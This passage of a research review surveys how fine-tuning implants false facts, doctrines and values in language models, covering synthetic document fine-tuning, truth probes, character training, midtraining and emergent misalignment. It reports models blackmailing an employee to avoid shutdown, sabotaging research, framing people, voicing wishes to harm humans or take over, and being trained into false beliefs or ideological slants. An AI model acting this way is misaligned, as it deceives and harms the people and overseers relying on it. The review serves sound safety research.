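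A plain warning was far less effective. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. A longer version specified which parts were untrue. Either notice weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. The model could recognise the documents as unreliable when asked about them, but it still learned from them.

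### Longer reasoning and the activations

Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the implanted claims either. Slocum and colleagues trained six of them into Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons before answering. They had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, with prompts that asked for as many as 30 steps or for the equivalent of five seconds to a working day of thought. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In their cake example, it spent nearly 1,000 tokens on the question, noted that 350°F is common advice, and settled on the implanted figure of 450°F.

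The researchers suspect that training for reasoning doesn't teach models to question what they already believe. If so, the result shows only that Qwen rarely reconsidered the claim, not that the claim would survive reconsideration. Evidence changed answers much more than reflection did. When a simulated web search returned a full description of the true world, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. But a search result supporting the falsehood changed the original model's answers roughly as often as the true description changed the fine-tuned model's. Models seem to defer to search results whether they are true or false, so this test doesn't measure the depth of the implanted belief very well.

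Ordinary truth probes gave encouraging results, but they are hard to interpret. The researchers trained a probe on 200 statements about people, companies and other real things, then applied it to multiple-choice answers. An implanted claim passed only if the probe classified it as true and its correct counterpart as false. Claims implanted by either SDF or prompting usually passed, except the most egregious ones. The prompted models had given up the same claims in debate, so passing doesn't guarantee a lasting belief. When the probe was applied to ordinary conversations instead, it often classified the false claims as true even in the original model, which suggests that it transferred poorly to that format.

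The adversarial probe is a stricter test because its training data include implanted facts. The researchers used the same kind of synthetic documents to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added to the set 20 facts the model already knew. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. Since the true implanted facts also came from such documents, the probe could not succeed just by recognising their style. It still identified most of the false facts, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before.

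Even so, a probe that can tell implanted facts from real ones doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted ones. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found that the probe relied partly on features for false statements and imaginary scenarios, but also on a feature for normal or typical things. The synthetic documents often called their claims surprising or unexpected, so the probe may have detected this framing.

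Training on the cake claim did not always change a model's belief in related claims. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used SDF on two smaller models, both Llama 3, and measured their beliefs with truth probes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the cake claim's average score rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the scores of 20 statements that it should have made more likely stayed near 0.47. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the claim's score rose from 0.27 to 0.80 and that of the related statements from 0.48 to 0.75. This model's scores for unrelated statements also changed, so part of the rise was not specific to the related statements.

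### Plausibility and consistent documents

How plausible the original model finds a claim predicts fairly well how deeply SDF can implant it. Before fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues had the model choose between the false and true versions of each fact, and recorded the probability it gave the false one. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less predictive.

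Less plausible claims also need more text. Models usually began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and belief in egregious claims kept rising beyond that. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones, given the same amount of training. For an egregious claim about programmers' habits, however, reducing 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

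To find out what makes a document persuasive, the researchers started with poor documents and had Claude improve one quality at a time. Some of the originals contradicted the description of the imagined world, some referred to the claim only vaguely, and some still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the description raised belief in the claim substantially, as did stating the claim clearly. Making them realistic had little effect. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known experts and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody.

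This is less strange because training rewards the network only for predicting the text, whether or not the source deserves trust. If every document says 450°F, the network can reduce its error by making that answer more likely everywhere. If some say 425°F and others mention only "a high heat", no single answer helps as much. The model did not need to mistake the documents for real ones. Before it was trained on them, Llama rated most of them as highly likely to be machine-written.

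The researchers compared fine-tuning on 40,000 paraphrases of one description with fine-tuning on 40,000 documents of many kinds. Both taught the model to give the false answer to a direct question, but the varied documents were much better at changing its behaviour in related tasks and estimates. This may be because a recipe, a safety manual and a history of baking each connect the temperature to different things the model has already learned.

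### One model that accepts any fact

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact a user placed in a special tag in its system prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Claude wrote 10,280 false facts in 31 fields, from geology to internet memes, and the researchers generated up to about 500 documents for each one they used. During training, the tag held a fact, and the model learned to predict a document written as if that fact were true. The training data also included true facts and ordinary instructions, some with an empty or irrelevant tag, to keep the model's behavior otherwise unchanged.

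The researchers then tested Qwen3 8B with facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as belief if it relied on the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning named the tag or prompt as the source. A model that writes "according to the provided facts" is following an instruction rather than expressing a belief.

| Number of facts in training | Belief in unseen facts |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.09 |
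| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came with the first 100 training facts, and after that each tenfold increase in the number of facts raised belief by about 0.1. Adding more documents about the same facts helped less. In a separate experiment with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised belief only from 0.28 to 0.32. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which made the main test easier. On facts from two public datasets, belief was lower but followed the same trend, rising from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

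The model also made up support for the claims in its tags. When a tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, a version based on OLMo 2 7B had to explain why Apple's own history gives Cupertino and 1976, and it attributed the discrepancy to a 2006 branding strategy. On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the tag model came close to models trained with SDF on only the fact being tested. It did worse on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt more often, and on events after its training data ended.

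The tag model also gave up false facts more easily under challenge than models trained on single facts. In one set of conversations, a user asked about the fact, told the model that reliable sources disagreed, and then told it to correct itself. The tag model maintained the false fact to the end in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. For the cake claim, this suggests that a tag might be enough to change a recipe, but that training on the claim itself would make the model more likely to maintain it when a user objects.

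Sutradhar and Roger added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source. The model then kept the fact in 55% of conversations, up from before, and matched single-fact SDF on some tests. But the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. There is a similar doubt about a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it followed about 90% of unseen ones, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt was at most 20%.

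Because behaviour could be misleading, the researchers also looked at the activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to output. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten strongest words were ones such as "false" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words and the tag model averaged 0.01, the same as for a true fact.

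The low reading could mean that the tag model accepts the fact, but training also weakened its response to other falsehoods. For untagged false statements in the system prompt, the count was 1.74 for the original model and only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. Before reinforcement learning, the reading also had almost no correlation (0.03) with which facts the tag model would defend. The lens is therefore better evidence that the model has stopped flagging tagged facts as false than that it believes them.

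### Damage to other beliefs

A model that learns one falsehood may become worse at recognising others. Sutradhar and Roger measured this by asking the model whether something is real or fictional, a test from Peter Nutter and colleagues. The model's probability that the thing is real is its next-token probability for "real" divided by its total for "real" and "fictional". Keeling and Street use a similar formula for "yes" and "no".

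The researchers paired 24 real things with 24 invented ones of the same type. For example, they paired the mineral olivine with "orrenite" and the Irrawaddy River with the "Ondari River". The separation is the average probability for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a perfect score is 1. They also used well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts.

| Measure | Original model | SDF on one fact (average of 25 models) | Tag model |
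|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that real things are real | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.958 |
| Probability that invented things are real | 0.008 | 0.343 | 0.116 |
| Separation, invented things | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.842 |
| Separation, well-known fiction | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.985 |

The fine-tuned models became more likely to accept unfamiliar names as real, but they did not start to doubt real things. This may be because they had learned from thousands of documents that presented nonexistent things as fact. Their responses to well-known fiction mostly stayed the same, which matches Dies and colleagues' finding that made-up statements lie closer to real ones in the activations than familiar fiction does. Scores on three tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics also stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would miss the damage. The tag model may have been less affected because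 its training data included true facts and ordinary instructions.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the cake study, found a similar loss when it tested a truth probe on 40 simple true and false statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". In the original 8-billion-parameter model, true statements scored on average 0.88 higher than false ones. The gap fell to 0.78 after training on the cake claim, to 0.73 after a claim about a new dwarf planet, and to 0.67 after a claim that the results of arithmetic depend on location. Retraining the probe on the altered models did not remove the effect.

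The study attributes this to the false content, because training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap unchanged. But training on mathematics problems, which implanted no false claim, reduced the gap to 0.75, a larger drop than the cake claim caused. Some of the loss may therefore come from training on any unusual material. The arithmetic claim did the most damage, but its training set had 80,000 documents, compared with 40,000 for the cake claim, so the greater damage could be due to the more absurd claim or the larger dataset.

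## Training a model to profess a worldview

Religious and political doctrines include claims about what one ought to do. A false oven temperature doesn't, though it can change a recipe. A model fine-tuned to say that an act is wrong might refuse to help with it, or might condemn the act when asked and help anyway. On Schwitzgebel's account, only the model that refuses comes close to believing the doctrine.

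### Catholic answers without Catholic refusals

An experimenter who writes on the forum LessWrong tested this with Catholicism, because chatbots rarely refuse requests on Catholic grounds. Refusals to help with murder or fraud would have shown little, since a model can learn them in pretraining from the many examples on the web of chatbots refusing such requests. The experimenter also started from a 12-billion-parameter base model from Mistral, which had not been through the post-training that teaches an assistant its usual refusals.

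The fine-tuning data consisted of 6,000 questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model. Ordinary questions on subjects such as mathematics and geography made up 45%. Another 45% invited a Catholic answer, for example by asking whether abortion is always wrong, how a just God could send someone to hell, or which thinker of the 13th century deserves more attention. Some of these answers attributed a teaching to the Church, while others stated it as fact, and none were refusals. In the last 10%, the assistant refused because a question was unclear, was too broad or needed live information. The experimenter read these refusals to make sure none gave a moral reason.

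According to an LLM judge, the trained model refused about 80% of roughly 40 requests that a strict Catholic would turn down. It refused only 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to Catholicism, so it had not learned to refuse everything. At least one of those refusals was defensible, because the request concerned communism, which Church teaching opposes.

A second model, trained on equal parts ordinary and Catholic answers with no refusals, refused only about 17% of the Catholic test requests and deflected another 17%. Sometimes it stated the Catholic position and then helped anyway. The doctrine apparently gave the model a reason to refuse, but the model also needed examples of an assistant refusing something. The experimenter's explanation is that a persona who tries to answer every question, however garbled, is unusually compliant and might not object on moral grounds either.

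Another useful control would be a model trained on the ordinary answers and the neutral refusals, without any Catholic material. Models may refuse the test requests more readily than the unrelated ones even without religious training, and this control would measure any such difference.

### An invented religion

The Catholic model might also have copied its refusals instead of inferring them from doctrine, since its pretraining text probably included many Catholics declining to do things their Church forbids. To rule this out, the experimenter invented a religion called Gramenism, whose God is the Eternal Blade that lives in all grasses. Its central evil is monoculture, so believers don't eat bread made from a single grain, and they abhor lawns with only one kind of grass.

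The pretraining text contained no examples of Gramenists refusing anything, so the model had to learn the whole religion from fine-tuning. The experimenter used 12,000 question-answer pairs in the same proportions as before, again with no refusals on religious grounds. The model refused about 60% of requests that went against Gramenist principles. Some of its failures came from misunderstanding the doctrine. For example, it gave a recipe for single-grain bread, apparently believing that Gramenists loved such bread.

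This makes it unlikely that the model was repeating particular refusals from its pretraining text. It could still have relied on a general pattern, since that text describes many religions whose followers avoid what their faith forbids. A model that knows the pattern only has to learn what Gramenism forbids. The model did go from asserting beliefs to acting on them, but this may be easier for a religion with taboos than for a worldview whose practical demands are vague.

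One person ran the experiment and called the results preliminary. The experimenter also doubted that LLM judges are reliable, though the judge's figure matched the experimenter's own reading. The small number of questions leaves a wide margin of error. If the 40 Catholic requests were a random sample of all such requests, the true refusal rate could plausibly be from 65% to 90%, and from 9% to 32% for the model without neutral refusals. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap between the two models is probably real. The experimenter doubts that commercial models' refusals come from a coherent ethical view in the same way, because developers train those models on a mixture of safety rules, corporate requirements and moral concerns.

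### Political conversations and value surveys

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, studies worldviews that models already know well. It describes training models on liberal or conservative conversations, then testing them with direct political questions, broader questions about their worldview, and a task that measures gender bias. The models' answers shifted less on questions further from the training subject, but the training still affected the gender-bias task.

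The same researchers also used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. These changed what the models said about those subjects, but not their behaviour on downstream tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts did affect related tasks, perhaps because a model needs an oven temperature to write a recipe whatever its values, whereas a fact about farm animals should change its dinner recommendation only if it gives weight to the animals' suffering. Conversations in which the assistant expresses a political outlook train such values more directly. But the two halves of the study used different subjects as well as different formats, so the format may not explain all of the difference in results.

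Even fine-tuning on numerical ratings can change a model's behaviour. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes fine-tuning three small models on answers to a survey of ten values, each rated from 1 to 6. When the training answers lowered one value to 1 and left the others unchanged, the models' behaviour shifted away from that value. Raising a value to 6 had a much weaker effect on two of the models and little effect on the third, perhaps because most of the original ratings were already high.

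These results show that training a model on assertions can change how it acts, but they don't show that its actions will match those assertions. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that models' responses did not necessarily follow values they strongly endorsed, such as benevolence and security. Step-by-step reasoning didn't narrow the gap between stated values and actions, which the study measured at 0.179 with reasoning and 0.169 without it.

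### Character training

In character training, developers deliberately use the same mechanism to try to give an assistant a consistent set of traits and values. They often start from a written description called a constitution or model specification. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, and credits several Claude models as co-authors. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec.

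The companies don't publish their full training methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released an open version, the method that Sturgeon and colleagues later applied to historical personas. They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one. Each consists of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model to be trained answers the same prompts as usual. Training then teaches the smaller model to prefer the first kind of reply, $y^+$, to its own, $y^-$, by reducing

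$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the truth probes, $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a reply, $\pi_0$ is that probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant that Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters, so training can succeed by making the old reply less likely without making the in-character reply more likely. Maiya and colleagues counteract this by adding a term that directly rewards the in-character reply.

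The partly trained model then generates 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of the same character. Training on these texts is meant to teach it details that are not in the constitution.

To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, then used a classifier to identify the character from the reply. On average across the three small models tested, the classifier identified the character more reliably when it came from training than when it came from a system prompt or altered activations. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued from there. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 on these continuations when training included the self-written texts and 0.79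 when it didn't.

Most of this evidence is about how the trained characters speak. When asked where to buy steroids, several declined, each in its own tone, such as sarcastic or loving. The different tones show that the persona has changed, but they don't show whether its professed values would affect a harder decision.

### Reasons and verdicts

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested harder decisions. In one fictional scenario, a model reading a company's email learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In other scenarios, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs on average.

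The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios. They then generated new answers with a system prompt that encouraged honesty, openness and respect for rules, and removed that prompt before training. In the new answers, the assistant reached the same kind of verdict but more often explained it in ethical terms. In a third dataset, users described their own dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice, so the AI itself was never tempted.

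| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Training tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

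In the final rewrite, Claude compared each piece of advice with the relevant part of the constitution and revised the advice to fit better. The last row shows that discussing ethical dilemmas did little unless the advice was good.

Training on advice also generalized better to new situations. On Anthropic's broader automated tests, the model trained on advice behaved better overall than the models trained on scenarios like those in the main test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

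One explanation is that many different rules can lead to the same verdict. A model that declines to blackmail someone may have learned to respect privacy, to avoid emails about affairs, or to recognise a test. Suppose a character who respects privacy and one who merely recognises tests would each decline 95% of the time. Training on the refusal alone then favours neither character. If the refusal comes with a sentence about why private information shouldn't be used as a weapon, and the first character is ten times as likely to write that sentence, training on it favours the first character. A reason also applies to cases that look nothing like the example, which may be why training on advice about users' problems affected what Claude did about its own.

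Kutasov and colleagues propose a similar account but say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the system prompts encouraged deference and openness as well as explanation.

In a more controlled comparison, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found no such benefit. They gave an open model the same five rules in three versions, which offered no reason for the rules, said that the constitution required them, or derived them from loyalty to the United States. The models behaved similarly across the three versions. Khursheed and colleagues contrast this with Li and colleagues' work on model specifications, which found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules. The kind of reason may matter, because deriving honesty from a national interest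 gives a model less to apply elsewhere than explaining what is wrong with deception. Khursheed and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they could have missed a modest effect.

### Knowing the rules and following them

Developers can also teach a constitution through documents, as in synthetic document fine-tuning. They call this midtraining when they do it before the model learns to act as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues found that training an experimental model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But learning about Claude's values was not quite the same as adopting them, since even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

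Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash. After midtraining on documents about its supposed traits, the model could list them before it reliably showed them in conversation. Training on example chats was more dependable and improved behaviour in longer conversations and in tasks with tools, which the examples did not include. But one dataset, meant to teach the model to clarify vague requests, made it ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

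*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied the gap in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive.

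When the two motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had determined how the models interpreted identical examples. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced these rates to 13% and 46%.

The trained values are less fragile than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples didn't show which motive to follow. Only the 164 demonstrations did, and they had more effect than the documents. The model that had mostly stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a questionnaire about its values would not have revealed the change.

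The documents also described two charter clauses that the example assignments never illustrated. Even when all the example assignments supported the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed these clauses only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that was not trained on documents about the charter. The benefit of the documents shrank when the researchers removed their worked examples of the two clauses and left only descriptions. The Gramenist model learned Gramenism's refusals without demonstrations of them, but its training had at least included other refusals it could imitate.

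### Later training and pressure

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents can fade. The researchers trained two copies of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories, with AIs behaving well in one copy's stories and badly in the other's. They then trained both copies in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Afterwards, the copies differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the stories, but not consistently in ordinary chats or in tasks where they acted on their own. On some tests, the copy trained on stories about bad AIs behaved better. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training.

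The subject of later training also affects how much of a trained value remains. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers first taught a model compassion for animals. Further fine-tuning on helpful replies lowered its compassion score below the base model's, while fine-tuning on code left it at about the base model's level. Helpful replies may teach a model not to raise moral concerns that the user didn't ask about.

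Rewarding the desired conduct directly appears to be more robust. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. When the special conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant gain, so the improvement came from what the researchers rewarded, not from the topics.

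The trained model was also less affected by a prompt telling it to act as a bad medical adviser. Its average score on health tests fell from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's fell from 0.40 to 0.14. A prompt encouraging careful advice helped both models about equally, so the trained model hadn't just become harder to steer. It did become somewhat more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests instead of 1.5%. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

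A model that resists a prompt to change its behaviour can still change when it is rewarded for the opposite behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues gave their character-trained models further reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking one of the rules. The models learned to break it, but kept some of their trained character in other situations. In one of the two experiments, their written reasoning usually included an argument that the rule didn't apply to the case. The original model, after the same training, often broke the rule without justification.

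## How narrow training data shift views on unrelated subjects

The Catholic and Gramenist training sets explicitly stated the doctrine the experimenter wanted the models to follow. Fine-tuning can also change what a model says about subjects that don't appear in the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, training on 200 answers about economics changed a model's views on criminal justice. In another, training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were the 19th century.

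### Insecure code and old bird names

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with replies that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes models trained this way as expressing desires to harm humans or take over the world. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Sturgeon and colleagues also produced it with bad medical advice.

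In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that training data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, from health to car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When correct and incorrect data were mixed, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but not until 75% of the code was.

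A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning erases safety training. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Misalignment still spread, even though a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example. They took this to suggest that the model already had some representation of misaligned behaviour that training could easily strengthen.

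*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. Its new datasets raised the share of coherent answers from 67% to 99%. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

The effect may be more fragile than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after training on a few good examples. Most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in length between the good and bad replies. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly.

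In December 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that harmless training data can also shift a model's views on unrelated subjects, an effect they called "weird generalization". A model trained on outdated names for birds answered other questions as if it were in the 19th century. For example, it stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. The same line of work produced the model that sometimes called itself Hitler after training on harmless biographical details, and contradicted itself about who it was. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists a pro-Israel slant as the effect of another of the datasets.

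### From economics to everything else

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested data that a company might plausibly train a model on, whereas few would use flawed code or Victorian ornithology. They had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose. One question was what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital and profits damage efficiency, while the left-leaning answer points out that capital belongs mostly to the rich and calls for taxing it.

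The instructions for writing the answers forbade partisan vocabulary and any mention of parties or politicians. The researchers checked that every answer was defensible and stayed on the subject, and all datasets passed OpenAI's moderation. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each dataset for four passes.

To measure what changed, they asked the models questions on many subjects, several times each. An LLM judge placed every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score is further left. Suppose each model answers the same question $N$ times, and the judge scores the answers on one dimension, such as social values. If the fine-tuned model's scores are $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and the original model's are $b_1,\dots,b_N$, the shift is the difference between the two averages:

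$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}b_i$$

If answers about prison sentences averaged 0.60 before training and 0.41 afterwards, the shift would be −0.19. Graham and colleagues averaged these shifts within each category of questions. They define the breadth of ideological generalisation as the range of categories in which the average shift differs reliably from zero.

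| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Practical finance and business, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Practical finance and business, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

The economics models moved in the expected direction on most political subjects, and also on everyday ones such as food and holiday plans. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The answers in the workplace dataset read like a consultant's advice on ordinary workplace matters, including office attendance and exit interviews, yet just 50 of them moved the model nearly as far as 200 left-leaning economics answers did.

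The model trained on balanced economics answers also moved to the right of GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. This result also means that GPT-4.1 is not a neutral baseline, so a shift of −0.186 measures how far the model moved from GPT-4.1, not its final political position.

Training on musical taste had a similar effect. In one pair of datasets, 100 answers about songs and artists favoured either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop, without any political content. The country model moved right politically and the other moved left. A second pair contrasted a snobbish love of classical music with an openness to all genres. The results were less consistent, and the model trained on the classical answers moved left on the environment. Graham and colleagues' explanation is that a snobbish music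 professor doesn't fit neatly on either side of politics.

### Tone, and some extreme answers

The food-safety datasets ranged from scientific to credulous instead of varying in their politics. There were three sets, each with 100 answers to the same questions. One was plainly scientific, one kept the facts but sounded like a wellness magazine, and one was pseudoscience.

| Measure | Original model | Scientific | Accurate, wellness tone | Pseudoscience |
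|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulity on health questions (0–1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Credulity on control questions (0–1) | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

Training on accurate answers written in a wellness tone made the model sound far more credulous about health and less likely to correct a user's dangerous delusions. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and the score of the model trained on pseudoscience fell to 0.10. But scores on the control questions also changed, which they hardly did in the economics experiment, so the judge may have rated the wellness tone itself as credulous. The drop in pushback is better evidence of a change that matters. The pseudoscience model also lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, while the other models stayed within one point of the original.

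Leading questions produced answers far more extreme than anything in the training data. When prompted for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning economics model generated an argument that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. A more conversational version of the right-leaning model reproduced the pseudoscientific claim that genes explain most of the difference in average IQ between Black and white people.

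The researchers wrote 85 prompts to elicit hard-right views and 85 to elicit hard-left ones, and had a judge rate how extreme each answer was on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning economics model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts, and the left-leaning one's rose from 0.11 to 0.37 on the hard-left prompts. However, the right-leaning model also reached 0.31 on the hard-left prompts. The scores are therefore not a clean measure of ideology, because either the training made the model more likely to give extreme answers in both directions, or the judge gave high scores to extreme right-wing replies to left-wing prompts.

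### Prompting, other tests and mixed data

Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, putting five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt. On new economics questions, prompting reproduced most of the shift from fine-tuning. On other subjects, it often moved answers in the same direction, but less, particularly for the right-leaning data. The researchers call this difference "amplification" and suggest using few-shot prompting to preview, without training, where fine-tuning will push a model. However, fine-tuning sometimes caused large shifts where the five examples caused none. The fine-tuned model also went through 200 examples four times, while the prompted one read five examples once, so the amount of data, rather than the method, might explain much of the gap.

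The effect may not be large in every model or on every test. In the smaller open model Gemma 3 12B, the same economics data produced average shifts of only +0.09 and −0.04. On OpinionsQA, a benchmark built from opinion surveys, GPT-4.1's partisan score went from +0.05 to +0.07 after left-leaning training and to +0.01 after right-leaning training. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the larger figures on the main test, because judges from three other providers gave almost the same results, as did a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

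The oddest result is that training on economics also shifted the models' choices between physical directions. The researchers asked 160 questions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, or to stir clockwise or counterclockwise. The original model chose the "right" option 47% of the time, compared with 54% or 55% for the models trained on right-leaning economics and 39% to 42% for those trained on left-leaning economics. Choices between east and west did not change.

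Conservatives have no political reason to stir soup clockwise, so this looks like word association. The training answers were supposed to contain no partisan vocabulary, so the model probably made the link between this kind of economics and the word "right" itself. Some of the shifts on other subjects might arise in the same shallow way.

The researchers also mixed the slanted economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, which remained significant in all ten political categories. The right-leaning model lost most of its shift and stayed significantly different in only two categories. The ordinary data may have carried some of GPT-4.1's own left-leaning tendencies, which would have counteracted the right-leaning answers more than the left-leaning ones, but nobody has tested this. In the study of self-contradiction described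 earlier, the same kind of mixing restored the consistency of models trained on slanted economics, so a model can answer consistently even though its views have shifted.

### The sort of author who would write this

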